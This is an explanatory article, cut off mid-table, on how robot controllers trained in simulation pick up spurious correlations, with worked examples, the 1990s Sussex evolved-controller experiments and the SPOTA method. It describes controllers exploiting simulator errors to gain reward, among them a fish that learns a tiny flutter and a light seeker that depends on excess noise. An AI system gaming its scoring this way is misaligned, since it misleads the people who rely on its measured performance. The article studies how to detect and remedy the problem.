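# Spurious correlations in robots trained by reinforcement learning in simulation

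## How robots learn in simulation, and what a spurious correlation is

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A program acts, receives a numerical score, and adjusts itself to score higher on later attempts. Roboticists use this method to train machines to walk, grasp, fly and drive. They usually run the attempts in a simulator, software that computes how the robot and the objects around it would move, and then copy the trained controller onto the physical robot. The controller may work there immediately, or it may fail. One common reason for failure is that training rewarded the controller for relying on a spurious correlation, a regularity that held in the simulator but does not hold outside it.

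Controllers can overfit to effects found only in simulation. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) traces this concern back at least to a 1992 paper by Brooks.

### Why the training happens in a simulator

A walking robot trained by deep reinforcement learning, in which the controller is a neural network, often needs tens of millions of samples to learn a usable gait. In *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020) estimate that collecting them on a physical robot can take months. The robot falls repeatedly, wears out its motors, and needs a person to set it upright and watch the hardware. A simulator runs orders of magnitude faster than real time, and many copies can run at once. It also resets automatically, and there is no hardware to break. Ibarz and colleagues could train Minitaur, a small four-legged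 robot, to walk in simulation within two to three hours.

Training times have dropped a lot since. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, took 15 minutes on one consumer graphics card to train walking policies for two humanoid robots, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1. They also ran policies trained with this recipe on the physical robots. Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *XMimic and XSoma*, took 46 seconds on four data-centre GPUs, excluding start-up and compilation, to train a simulated G1 to reach its target for walking on rough ground. They have so far tested that policy only in simulation.

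### States, actions, rewards and two sets of dynamics

Suppose a robot arm has to push a box across a table and onto a mark. The *state* is the full physical situation at one moment, including the angles of the joints, the position and speed of the box, and the friction between the box and the table. The robot has no direct access to most of the state. Its sensors provide an *observation*, such as a camera image and some joint readings. The robot responds with an *action*, a command to its motors. It then receives a *reward*, a number that the designer's formula computes from what happened, such as 1 when the box stops on the mark and 0 otherwise. The *policy*, written π, is the trained function that maps observations to actions.

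One attempt from start to finish is an *episode*, and the *return* is the total reward that a policy collects in it:

R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

Many methods multiply later rewards by a discount factor slightly below one, so that earlier rewards count for more. Because the return varies from one attempt to the next, training searches for the policy, π, with the highest average return, J(π).

What leads from one state to the next is the *dynamics*, a rule P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′ when the robot takes action a in state s. A robot trained in simulation has to do with two such rules. The simulator computes P_sim. The physical world follows P_real, which nobody can write down in full. Training raises J_sim(π), the average return under P_sim, while the engineer wants a high J_real(π), the average return under P_real. The difference between them,

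J_sim(π) − J_real(π),

is the *sim-to-real gap*, or reality gap.

Usage of "reality gap" varies. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey of the field, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) reserve the term for differences between the simulated and real environments. They call the difference in return the "performance gap" and take its absolute value. Keeping the sign is useful because simulators can overstate or understate real performance. For *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025), researchers replayed commands from a robot's real attempts in a simulator. The replays tended to succeed too often at packing a toy, but some pushes of a T-shaped block that had worked on the real table failed in the simulator. The researchers suspect simplified contact in the packing task and a slightly wrong friction coefficient or starting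 position in the pushing task.

A gap of zero is no achievement by itself, either. A robot that stands still in simulation and on the laboratory floor has one.

### Where simulators depart from the world

Simulators leave things out to run fast, and Aljalbout and colleagues describe these omissions in detail. Contact between objects is among the most poorly modeled parts. Real materials deform under pressure, friction changes with sliding speed, and two surfaces can alternate between sticking and slipping. Most physics engines replace these effects with point contacts, simplified friction laws or stiff springs, which can produce forces that no real object would exert.

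Simulated motors typically deliver exactly the commanded torque immediately. Physical motors lag behind the command, have dead zones and play in the gears, and weaken when the battery's voltage drops under load. The manufacturer's firmware often contains filters between the policy and the motor that researchers can't access. Simulators usually add random noise of a fixed size to a perfect sensor measurement, whereas a real depth camera loses patches of the image at the edges of objects. In a real robot, the electronics that drive the motor also add a delay of hundreds of microseconds, and the communication link adds its own delay and occasionally loses a message.

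Ibarz and colleagues found no consensus in the field on which of these causes matter most. After many experiments with legged robots, they mainly blamed motor behaviour and unmodelled delay.

A simulator can also have the right equations but a wrong number in them. Aljalbout and colleagues briefly note that the policy then overshoots or undershoots. The example of the box on the table shows how this happens.

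### A box that slides too far

Let the arm push the box, release it at speed v and leave it to slide. Friction pulls back with a force μmg, where μ is the coefficient of friction, m the mass of the box and g the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 m/s². The box stops once friction has absorbed its kinetic energy, so ½mv² = μmgd. The mass cancels, and the sliding distance is

d = v² / (2μg).

In the simulator μ is 0.5, and the mark lies 10.2 cm beyond the point of release. The policy learns to release the box at 1 m/s, which puts it on the mark, since 1 / (2 × 0.5 × 9.81) is about 0.102 m. On the real tabletop μ is 0.3, so the same push sends the box 17.0 cm, 6.8 cm too far. The table compares this policy with two others that the robot might have learned.

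| Policy | Simulator, friction 0.5 | Real table, friction 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release at 1 m/s | 10.2 cm, on the mark | 17.0 cm, 6.8 cm past the mark |
| Release at 0.775 m/s | 6.1 cm, 4.1 cm short | 10.2 cm, on the mark |
| Keep following the box with the camera and correct | on the mark | on the mark |

In training, the fixed push at 1 m/s and the policy that follows the box earn the same reward. A policy that kept reading the box's position from the camera could brake the box or push it again on any table, but this earns no extra reward in a simulator with a single value of friction. With discounted reward, it may even earn slightly less, because corrections take time. Training therefore doesn't favour watching the box, and the robot learns whichever behaviour the search finds first. That is probably the fixed push, since it is simpler.

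A *spurious correlation*, then, is a link between a feature and return that holds under P_sim and fails under P_real. The feature may be something in the observation, such as the colour of a floor, or something in the robot's own behaviour, such as a release speed of 1 m/s. With f for the feature, the average return in simulation is higher when f is present than when it is absent,

E_sim[R | f] > E_sim[R | not f],

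and under P_real this advantage disappears or reverses. Statisticians use the phrase more narrowly, for two quantities that move together although neither causes the other. The release speed would not qualify on their definition, because in the simulator it really does cause the box to stop on the mark. For a robot that is about to leave the simulator, what counts is whether the link survives the move.

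A *shortcut* is a behaviour that earns reward by relying on a spurious correlation. The word's standard meaning in machine learning comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on the usual benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions, such as the real world.

### Errors that a policy gains from, and errors that hurt everyone

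Muratore and colleagues point out that the learner can exploit its simulator. *Simulator exploitation* is a shortcut that relies on an error or simplification in the simulated physics to get return that the policy would not get under correct physics. Ibarz and colleagues describe how this happens when the simulator is a model learned from data. The model is inaccurate in some situations, and a search for high return finds those where its predictions are too optimistic. The search makes these errors dangerous because it favours policies that benefit from them, whereas a policy chosen without regard to return would encounter favourable and unfavourable errors alike.

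A soft robotic fish supplies a recent example. Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026), in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, trained its controller in a cheap fluid model that keeps no record of the wake and computes thrust from the momentary speed of the tail alone. For a tail that beats with amplitude A and frequency f, the relevant speed and the thrust are

v = A · 2πf, thrust ∝ v².

In the model, a tail stroke with a tenth of the amplitude and ten times the frequency therefore produces the same thrust. Real fish produce thrust through vortices, with large, visible strokes. A policy that controlled the motor directly learned a tiny, rapid flutter instead. The researchers had fitted the fluid model to measurements only up to 4 Hz. Frequencies below that limit held 92% of the power in the tail's velocity in the measured runs, but only 44% under the policy. The researchers wrote that a policy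 can gain reward by exploiting anything the model cannot penalize.

Maloney and colleagues prevented the flutter by having the policy set the parameters of a rhythm generator with a limit on its frequency. On the real fish, this version came within 5 cm of 11 of 22 fixed targets when nothing disturbed it. They have good reason to expect the fluttering policy to fail in the water, but they never tested it there.

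*Plain mismatch* is an error that would have harmed any policy, whatever it had learned. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case in the simulated benchmarks that researchers use to compare finished robot policies. One task is to put a can into a basket. The physics engine, PhysX, sometimes calculates that the can overlaps the basket's thin wall by about two centimetres when the two are not touching, and it removes this false overlap in a single step. In one episode the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 m/s, the can flew out, and the benchmark recorded a failure. Such failures happen even to a skilled controller. The benchmark's own scripted demonstrator, which works from the exact positions of the objects, failed in 22 scenes, and in 16 of them the engine had thrown the object out.

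The size of a mismatch between the simulator and the real robot is a poor guide to how much performance drops outside simulation. Maloney and colleagues measured the fish's motor only after the trials in the pool. They had trained with a near-rigid simulated motor that had a position gain of 800 and no delay, while the real one had a gain of about 5.4 and a delay of about 14 milliseconds. The policy with the frequency ceiling had still reached its targets.

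The sliding box falls somewhere between exploitation and mismatch. The fixed push is a shortcut because it depends on the wrong friction value, but it did not benefit from the error. Training in a simulator with friction 0.3 would have produced a push of 0.775 m/s and the same return. The case is not plain mismatch either, because the policy that follows the box still puts it on the mark on the real table.

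### The intervention test

Because success alone does not show what a policy depends on, one has to change one suspected feature, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the behaviour changes. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this *intervention test* on two simulated agents in a T-shaped maze. An agent turns left or right at the junction, and a reward pill lies at one of the two ends. The floor is either grass or sand. Agent A trained only in mazes where each type of floor always went with the same side for the pill. Agent B trained on all four combinations of floor and side.

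In mazes like those A was trained in, both agents reached the pill about 99% of the time. The researchers then moved the pill at random without changing the floor. B still went to the pill in 99.6% of runs, but A went to it only about half the time, 54% for a pill on the left and 47% for one on the right. When they set the floor independently of the pill, A's turn followed the floor in roughly 99% of runs, and B's turns were unrelated to it. The probability that A turned left given that the pill *was* on the left was 0.996, but the probability that it turned left when the experimenter *put* the pill there, which is written P(left | do(pill left)) in causal inference, was 0.536.

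Moving the pill is enough to show that agent A does not rely on the pill. Déletang and colleagues caution that discovering that it relies on the floor can be much harder, because somebody first has to suspect the floor.

In a simulator, the suspected feature can be a physics parameter such as friction. If the fixed push is run again with friction at 0.3 instead of 0.5, the box overshoots, so the push depended on the friction. Distinguishing exploitation from mismatch requires comparing the trained policy with a second one, such as a hand-written controller, before and after the error is corrected. If the trained policy was ahead only before the correction, its lead came from the error, which is exploitation. If both policies lose about the same amount of performance, the error is only a mismatch. The box example gives a mixed result, because the fixed push and the policy that follows the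 box perform equally well at friction 0.5, but only the fixed push does worse at 0.3.

Zhou and colleagues ran this kind of test on the flying can. They replayed the same commands from recorded episodes but changed one parameter, the maximum speed at which the physics engine can push overlapping bodies apart. In the basket task, 18 of one trained policy's 23 failures became successes, as did 13 of the scripted demonstrator's 22. The same simulator fault had caused most of the failures in both, as we would expect from a plain mismatch between simulation and reality.

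Holding everything else fixed was harder. When the researchers left the cap on throughout new attempts, in which the policy could choose new actions, the policy's success rate in a related basket task was 50%, compared with 87.5% in the original evaluation. The cap probably altered contacts that this task needs, and if so, adding it changed more than one feature.

### Neighbouring failures, remedies and current practice

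Some failures look like spurious correlations but have other causes. In *reward misspecification*, the training reward reinforces behaviour the designer did not want, so even a perfect simulator would not help. Ibarz and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns to open a door and is rewarded for staying close to the handle. If closeness is weighted too heavily, the robot may never learn to back off and approach again from a better angle. In a *capability failure*, the policy can no longer act competently toward any goal, as when a walking robot meets an unfamiliar floor and falls. In *goal misgeneralization*, the robot stays skilful in the new conditions but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

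Roboticists have two standard remedies for spurious correlations that come from the simulator's physics. *Domain randomization* trains one policy across many simulators with randomly drawn parameters, so a push tuned to a friction coefficient μ of 0.5 misses the target in most of them. *System identification* fits the simulator's parameters to measurements from the real robot. For the box, this means sliding it once on the real table and solving for μ.

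Most projects combine these approaches. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend building a simulation that contains the variables relevant to the task, making it as realistic as is practical, choosing training methods that can cope with the remaining differences, and training on many simulated copies at once. Engineers then test the policy on the real robot, adjust the simulator to match what they saw, and train again. They repeat this loop until the policy is reliable, which is why Seo and colleagues wanted fast training. Faster graphics cards don't speed up the test on the real robot, however, and engineers need that test to discover shortcuts they hadn't suspected.

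How well the recipe works depends on the task. *Physical AI* (2026) reports that walking policies trained entirely in simulation, with randomized dynamics and motor models learned from data, now routinely work on real legged robots without further training. Tasks that depend on contact, soft materials or vision typically still need some real data. The same work warns that data used to fit a simulator cannot also show that the fit is accurate. If μ was calculated from one slide of the box, checking it requires a second slide, preferably at a different speed.

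## Evolved controllers for a small wheeled robot, 1995–1997

In the mid-1990s, researchers at the University of Sussex described in detail how robot controllers came to depend on errors in a simulator. They produced these controllers by artificial evolution rather than reinforcement learning. Evolution starts from a population of random controllers, which at Sussex were small neural networks. A program runs each controller in the simulator, scores its *fitness*, and fills the next population with altered copies of the better ones. Fitness plays the same role as return in reinforcement learning, and both methods favor controllers that benefit from simulator errors. In evolution, if an error raises a controller's score, copies of that controller spread.

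The roboticist Rodney Brooks warned in 1992 that programs that work well on simulated robots would almost certainly fail on real ones. He thought real-world dynamics were very hard to simulate, and he noted that real sensors give at best a fuzzy approximation of what they measure. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested whether programs developed in a carefully measured simulation, with the right amount of random noise, would work on a real robot. They suspected that Brooks had in mind robots that were harder to simulate than theirs.

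### Thirty runs at three noise levels

The researchers used the Khepera, a cylindrical robot 5.8 cm across with two wheels and eight infrared sensors that can detect nearby objects and measure the surrounding light. They wrote equations for the wheels and sensors, then fitted the constants to readings from the real robot, an early case of system identification.

They set two tasks. In the first, the robot had to cover ground in a 50 cm square arena containing four cardboard cylinders. Its fitness was

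F = V(1 − √D),

where V is the summed speed of the wheels and D is the absolute value of the summed difference between the left and right wheel speeds, so turns to the left and to the right cancel out. The formula contains no term for collisions, because a robot in a cluttered arena cannot keep going fast and straight unless it avoids things. In the second task the robot had to approach a desk lamp from the far end of a larger arena, and its fitness fell with the square of its distance from the lamp, added up over the trial.

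The researchers evolved controllers for each task with no noise, with noise at the standard deviation they had measured on the robot, and with noise at twice that level. They did five runs for each combination of task and noise level, thirty in all. They then copied the resulting controllers to the real Khepera and scored each one out of ten for the quality of its behaviour in simulation and, separately, for how closely the real robot's behaviour matched the simulated one.

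| Task | Simulated noise | Average quality | Average match | Range of match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obstacle avoidance | none | 4.0 | 6.2 | 4–8 |
| Obstacle avoidance | as measured | 6.0 | 8.0 | 7–9 |
| Obstacle avoidance | double | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5–8 |
| Light seeking | none | 6.4 | 5.6 | 4–8 |
| Light seeking | as measured | 6.8 | 7.8 | 6–10 |
| Light seeking | double | 5.8 | 5.4 | 2–7 |

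Controllers evolved with the measured level of noise scored best on both marks in both tasks. However, the researchers assigned the marks subjectively and do not report hiding the noise level from whoever was judging. There were only five runs per condition, and the ranges overlap a good deal. The direction of the mismatch between simulation and reality is probably more informative than the average marks. Controllers evolved with too little noise generally moved more erratically on the real robot than in simulation, and most of those evolved with too much moved less erratically or responded less. The strongest evidence comes from two controllers whose failures the researchers could explain.

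### An exact right angle, and a robot that needed noise

One obstacle avoider evolved without noise always turned exactly ninety degrees. In the simulator, these turns took it around the room indefinitely and gave it a good fitness. The network was effectively blind on one side, but this did no harm as long as every lap was the same. The real Khepera never responds in quite the same way twice, so its turns were slightly off. It could not settle into the circuit and ran into objects on its blind side.

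The spurious correlation was between a fixed turn and a clear path. It held in the simulator because a simulated robot without noise reacts identically in identical situations. A small difference in the angle was enough to ruin the strategy. The judges gave this controller a 5 for match, which is not especially low, because the real robot behaved in a broadly similar way.

In the other, less intuitive case, a light seeker evolved with double noise scored 7 for quality in simulation and 2 for match, the lowest mark of all thirty. On the real robot it jittered from side to side, crept towards the lamp, and sometimes backed into the rear wall. It used one light sensor on each side, each driving the opposite wheel. When the robot faced the lamp squarely, both sensors were barely lit. The network sorted sensor readings into bands, and these readings fell in the lowest band, which produced no forward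 drive. In the simulator, the exaggerated noise occasionally pushed both readings into a higher band and the robot moved forward, but the real sensors had too little noise for this to happen.

This is simulator exploitation, because the controller got its fitness from the excess noise. Jakobi and colleagues don't report running the same network in the simulator at the measured noise level, which would have been a clean intervention test. They base their explanation on the network's wiring, and it fits the robot's behavior.

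So adding noise can create a shortcut as well as remove one. Jakobi and colleagues concluded that the noise level has to be right, which means measuring it. They also admitted that the Khepera, with its very accurate motors, was probably far easier to simulate than most robots.

### Jakobi's theory of what a controller may rely on

That conclusion was discouraging for anyone with a more complicated robot. Critics argued that validated simulations of such machines would take too long to build and run too slowly to be worth having. Evolving on the hardware was also slow. One group needed 65 hours to evolve collision-free driving on a real Khepera, whereas the simulated obstacle-avoidance runs took about 40 minutes each. In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, Jakobi (1997) proposed a method that does not require an accurate simulator.

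In Jakobi's argument, a designer first picks some interactions between the robot and its surroundings that are sufficient for the task, such as how the wheels respond to motor commands. Jakobi calls these interactions the *base set*, and the parts of the simulator that represent them its *base set aspects*. A simulator needs more than this to run, so the programmer fills the gaps with arbitrary values and rules, which he calls *implementation aspects*. A controller can come to depend on these even though they have no basis in reality.

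Suppose the designer knows only that a sensor returns some value between 0 and 13 when it points in a certain direction. That fact belongs to the base set. The program still has to produce a specific number every time, and the programmer might make it always 7 or draw it at random from the whole interval. Either choice is an implementation aspect. If the program always returns 7, a controller that responds only to 7 can do very well in simulation and then fail on a robot whose sensor returns 3 or 12.

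A controller is *base set exclusive* if its behaviour depends only on base set aspects. This would be enough for it to work on the real robot if the simulator represented those aspects perfectly. No simulator does, so the controller must also be *base set robust*, meaning it still performs the task when the modelled interactions are somewhat wrong. Controllers that keep correcting themselves from feedback, like the policy that followed the sliding box with a camera, tend to have this property.

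Jakobi counts a controller as successful if the real robot does the task. In the journal version, Jakobi stresses that this test does not compare simulated and real behaviour, so the real robot may move quite differently from the simulated one and still succeed. This is a better criterion than the 1995 mark for how well simulated and real behaviour matched, which was fairly lenient towards the robot that hit things.

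### Why variation between trials removes the benefit

Jakobi evolves base set exclusive controllers by changing every implementation aspect at random from one trial to the next and scoring each controller on its average over several trials. As an invented example, suppose one controller scores 100 when the sensor always reads 7 and 20 when the program generates the value in some other way. A second controller uses only the fact that the value lies between 0 and 13, and scores 80 regardless. If the program always returns 7, the first controller scores higher. If each trial instead uses one of three methods with equal probability, and only one of them returns a constant 7, the first controller averages (100 + 20 + 20) / 3, or about 47, which is below the second controller's 80.

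More generally, let p be the share of trials in which the arbitrary detail takes the form that the shortcut needs. Let g be what the shortcut gains over the other controller in those trials, and l what it loses in the rest. Selection favours the shortcut as long as

p·g > (1 − p)·l.

In a fixed simulator p is 1, so selection favours a shortcut that raises the score at all. Variation lowers p, but selection can still favour a shortcut that lowers the score only slightly when it fails. If the first controller had scored 75 instead of 20 in the unfavourable trials, its average would be about 83, and selection would still favour it. Jakobi therefore calls for enough variation that the only practical strategy is to ignore the detail.

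The variation has to come *between* trials. The double noise of 1995 changed from moment to moment, but it was present in every trial, so a controller could rely on it. Jakobi proposed varying the noise level from trial to trial, so that some trials have little noise and others have more. To get base set robust controllers, he also varied the base set aspects between trials, by roughly as much as the designer believes the model to be wrong. Reinforcement learning researchers later used much the same idea under the name domain randomization.

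If all this works, the simulator can be crude. But evolution may find no controller that copes with so much variation.

### A maze without a junction, and a triangle under disco lights

Jakobi tested the idea on two robots. The Khepera had to drive down the stem of a T-shaped maze, pass a light shining from one side, and turn towards that side at the junction, so it had to remember where the light had been. The simulator had about 300 lines of code and represented the maze as two separate straight corridors. When the robot reached the end of the first, the program rotated it by ninety degrees and put it in the middle of the second.

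This second corridor had an unbroken wall behind the robot, where the real maze has an opening. Jakobi therefore made the sensor readings from that stretch of wall unreliable by making them maximal in some trials, low in others, and random in the rest. He also varied the corridors' length, their width (between 13 and 23 cm), and the robot's starting angle. The simulated wheels had no noise within a trial, much like those of the robot that turned exact right angles in 1995. But a random offset to the wheel speeds made the robot curve differently in each trial, so a memorized turn would have been little use.

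The evolved network turned the correct way in all 60 trials on the real Khepera robot. Twenty of those trials were in a corridor 11 cm wide, narrower than any in the simulator.

The other robot was a camera that hung from a gantry and moved as if on wheels. It had to approach a white triangle on a black wall and ignore a white square. Researchers at Sussex had earlier evolved controllers for this task on the gantry itself, in about 36 hours. Those controllers were about 80% reliable in suitable lighting but failed completely under flashing lamps that the laboratory called the disco lights.

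Under these lamps, a camera pixel aimed at the black wall could return any value from 0 to 13, and one aimed at a white shape returned 14 or 15. Jakobi modelled these two ranges but not how the values arose within them. In some trials the values changed over time, in others they changed as the robot turned, and in others they stayed constant. Pixels aimed at the floor or ceiling returned arbitrary values from 0 to 15, so controllers could not use them.

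With the disco lights on, the real robot reached the triangle in 98 of 100 trials with the triangle on the right and 97 of 100 with the triangle on the left. One of the five failures happened while Jakobi's body blocked the lamps. In three others, the robot started from the farthest position, missed the triangle on its first turn and ran out of time.

These are good results, but they come from one evolved network per task, and Jakobi reports no comparison with the same simulators without the variation. So they show that controllers from very crude simulators can work on real robots, but only make it plausible that the variation was the reason. It is also unclear whether the gantry robot had learned to recognize triangles, because its network took input from just three pixels and Jakobi reports no trials with other shapes. The variation also had the drawback he had predicted. The networks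 from the earlier gantry experiments never evolved to do the task reliably in the varied simulator, and he had to switch to a different design.

### Someone has to find the arbitrary parts

Jakobi says the hardest part of making implementation aspects unreliable is identifying them. Some are obvious because the designer put them in on purpose, like the missing junction. Most are by-products of the modelling, and he says these can be "quite subtle and hard to spot". The agent that followed the floor instead of the pill raised the same difficulty. Designers in 1995 might not have thought to vary the exact repeatability of a turn before seeing a robot depend on it.

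Sometimes a designer can arrange a simulator's errors so that exploiting them does no harm. In *Running Across the Reality Gap* (1998), Jakobi evolved walking for a robot with eight legs and sixteen motors. In his simulator, unlike in reality, even a leg in the air helped to move the body, though it contributed less the higher it was. The way to score highest was to lift the legs that were swinging the wrong way and keep the others on the ground, which is also how to walk in reality. He added no random variation, and the controllers worked on the real robot, although he gives no trial counts. He cautions that this approach may be no use for many other robots, because the designer must know in advance what successful behaviour looks like and be able to model it separately from everything else.

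Koos, Mouret and Doncieux (2013), in *The Transferability Approach*, replied with a method that does not require the designer to list the arbitrary parts. They suspected that high fitness in simulation often conflicts with good transfer, because the highest-scoring controllers tend to exploit badly modelled effects. So they made transfer a second objective of the evolution. Their program occasionally selects a controller to run on the real robot and measures how much its behaviour differs from that in simulation. From these few measurements, it estimates the difference for all the untested controllers, assuming that controllers that behave similarly in simulation transfer about equally well.

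Evolution then keeps a controller unless another beats it on both fitness and estimated transfer. Selecting for transfer alone would favour controllers that leave the robot standing still. Koos and colleagues tried the method on a small wheeled robot that had to navigate and a four-legged robot that had to walk. In each case, about ten experiments on the physical robot were enough to find effective controllers that transferred well.

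This method could drop a controller like the one that turned exact right angles after it, or a controller that behaved similarly, did badly in a real trial, even if nobody had thought about turning angles. However, the estimate's accuracy is limited by the sample of behaviours tried on the robot, and an engineer cannot tell from a poor transfer score which part of the simulator to fix.

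## Two balancing machines and the bias of optimizing in a simulator

A small calculation supports Koos and colleagues' suspicion about the highest-scoring controllers. Suppose an engineer compares two policies that would each earn a return of 10 on the real robot. The simulator's score for each policy is 2 too high or 2 too low with equal probability, and the two errors are independent. Each policy's score is therefore correct on average.

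The engineer keeps the policy with the higher score. The four equally likely pairs of scores are (12, 12), (12, 8), (8, 12) and (8, 8), so the winner's average score is

(12 + 12 + 12 + 8) / 4 = 11.

The winner is still worth only 10. Nobody looked for an error in the simulator, but choosing the higher score made it more likely that an error had inflated the winner's score.

With k policies, the winner scores 8 only if the simulator underrates all of them, which has probability 2^(−k). The winner's expected score is therefore

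12 − 4·2^(−k),

or 11.875 for five policies and 11.996 for ten. More search means more bias, up to the largest error available. Reinforcement learning tries a new policy at every adjustment of the network's weights. Similar policies share much of their error, however, so a million small adjustments don't amount to a million independent draws.

### What averaging over simulators can and cannot remove

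Suppose the engineer now scores each policy in two simulators with independent errors and averages the scores. The error in each average is +2 with probability 1/4, 0 with probability 1/2 and −2 with probability 1/4. The better of two such averages is too high by 0.75 on average, down from 1 with one simulator. The table extends the calculation to more policies and simulators.

| Policies compared | One simulator | Two simulators | Four simulators |
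| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 1.89 | 1.45 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Averaging over simulators reduces the bias a lot when the choice is between two policies but hardly at all when it is among a hundred, so a search over more policies needs more simulators.

All of this assumes that the errors differ between simulators. If every simulator omits the same play in the gears, and the omission adds 2 to a policy's score, the average over a thousand simulators is still 2 too high.

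An error that affects all policies equally causes no selection bias. If the simulator is equally likely to score both policies at 12 or both at 8, the winner's average score is 10. The can that flew out of the basket is an example of this plain mismatch.

So far the bias has only distorted the engineer's estimate, because the two policies were equally good. If the second policy is worth 9 instead, it wins whenever the simulator overrates it and underrates the first, which happens a quarter of the time. The winner's average score is 10.75, but its average true worth is 9.75, so the engineer gets 1 less than the simulator predicted. Of this gap, 0.75 is the amount by which the score exceeds the best achievable return of 10, and 0.25 is the loss from sometimes picking the worse policy.

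### The general inequality

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, state the result for training in randomized simulators. Let θ stand for the policy's weights and ξ for one complete setting of the simulator's parameters, such as masses, friction and delays. J(θ, ξ) is the policy's average return in that simulator, and J(θ) is its average over the whole distribution from which the designer draws ξ. Training can only use a finite sample of n simulators, so it maximizes the estimate

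Ĵₙ(θ) = (1/n) · [J(θ, ξ₁) + … + J(θ, ξₙ)].

The *simulation optimization bias* is the expected maximum of the estimate minus the true maximum:

bₙ = E[max_θ Ĵₙ(θ)] − max_θ J(θ) ≥ 0.

For any fixed policy θ, the highest estimate in a sample is at least as high as the estimate for θ, so the expected highest estimate is at least E[Ĵₙ(θ)]. This equals J(θ) because the estimate is correct on average. This holds for every θ, including the truly best one, which proves the inequality. It is a case of Jensen's inequality.

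The derivation assumes that Ĵₙ(θ) is correct on average for each fixed policy, which holds if the program draws the simulators from the same distribution that defines J. It also assumes that training finds the policy with the highest estimate. It does not require the errors of different policies to be independent, although they were in the example. The bias can be zero, although Muratore and colleagues call it "always positive". This happens if one policy is best in every simulator, because training then finds that policy whichever simulators are drawn.

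They also show that the expected bias never grows as n increases. A policy's average return over n + 1 simulators equals the mean of its n + 1 smaller averages that leave out one simulator each. Choosing the best policy separately for each smaller average gives a mean at least as high as choosing one policy for all of them. The expected maximum average return over n + 1 simulators therefore cannot exceed the expected maximum over n.

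Optimization researchers knew of this effect long before roboticists used it. Muratore and colleagues credit Hobbs and Hepenstal, who proved in 1989 that optimizing a linear program gives optimistically biased results when the estimated coefficients contain errors.

An invented example from the 2019 work shows that the bias can arise even when the simulator's equations are exact. A catapult will shoot a person straight up, on Venus with probability 0.7 and on Mars with probability 0.3. The planets differ in gravity and in the catapult's spring. The person can set the spring's extension but doesn't know which planet it is, and wants the lowest average height. From the constants given, the best setting produces an average height of about 30.1 m. Optimizing over 30 randomly drawn launches instead gave a bias of about 0.91 m, so the lowest average height in the sample was typically that much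 lower than any setting can really achieve. The sample contained too many launches from one planet or the other, and the optimizer tuned the spring to that mix.

### SPOTA, step by step

Nobody can compute the bias directly, because that would require the true maximum over infinitely many simulators. Muratore and colleagues estimate a related quantity, the *optimality gap* of a trained policy θᶜ:

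G(θᶜ) = max_θ J(θ) − J(θᶜ).

This gap is how much lower the policy's return is, on average over the distribution, than that of the best possible policy. Simulation-based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment (SPOTA) keeps training a policy until an upper bound on the gap is small enough. The settings below are from the 2019 experiments.

1. Draw five simulators at random and train a *candidate* policy on its average return across them. The training method is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.
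2. Draw a fresh simulator and train a *reference* policy in it, starting from the candidate's weights. Repeat this until there are 20 references.
3. Run the candidate and each reference in that reference's own simulator, with the same starting positions and sensor noise for both. Subtract the candidate's average return from the reference's.
4. If the difference is negative, substitute another reference that beats the candidate in that simulator. If there is none, record zero.
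5. Resample the recorded differences 1,000 times with replacement and compute the mean of each resample, a procedure called the bootstrap. The upper confidence bound is twice the original mean minus the 5th percentile of the resampled means.
6. Stop if the bound is at or below a chosen threshold. Otherwise repeat the process with more simulators, ten for the candidate and two for each reference in the second round, then fifteen and three, and so on.

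For instance, if the mean difference is 40 and the 5th percentile of the resampled means is 34, the bound is 2 × 40 − 34 = 46. With a threshold of 50, training ends because the bound is below it.

The comparison deliberately favors each reference over the candidate by testing both in the simulator where the reference was trained. If each reference is the best possible policy for its simulator, the expected difference equals the true gap plus the simulation optimization bias. Neither term can be negative, so a small expected difference means that both are small.

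In practice, reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that a reference is the best policy. A weak reference makes the gap look smaller than it is. Muratore and colleagues call this the method's most notable limitation. Starting each reference from the candidate's weights may worsen the problem, because if the candidate is stuck with a poor strategy, all its references could inherit it.

The assessment also takes a lot of computation, because each round trains 21 policies. Only a fifth of the simulated experience goes into training the policy that will run on the robot. Using all of it would probably make that policy more robust, as the researchers acknowledge, but would leave nothing to test it against.

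### Trials on the Ball-Balancer and the Cart-Pole

Muratore and colleagues tested SPOTA on two laboratory machines made by Quanser. On the Ball-Balancer, two motors tilt a plate to bring a ball to its centre and keep it there. On the Cart-Pole, a motorized cart moves along a rail to keep a pole upright. The policies were small neural networks with two layers of 16 units.

The simulators varied masses, lengths, motor constants, friction, and gravity. They also delayed the policy's commands by up to 60 milliseconds on the Ball-Balancer and 20 on the Cart-Pole. Varying physical parameters lets a designer express uncertainty about one phenomenon, such as rolling friction, without changing the rest. The blog post *Quantifying the Transferability of Sim-to-Real Control Policies* describes this as the advantage over adding noise to the sensors and motors, as Jakobi and colleagues had done in 1995.

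The researchers compared SPOTA with two baselines. One was PPO in a single simulator with the manufacturer's parameter values. The other, Ensemble Policy Optimization (EPOpt), uses randomized simulators like SPOTA but concentrates on the attempts with the lowest returns, here the worst fifth. All three methods trained with simulated sensor noise, and none used data from the real machines.

| | Ball-Balancer | Cart-Pole |
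| --- | --- | --- |
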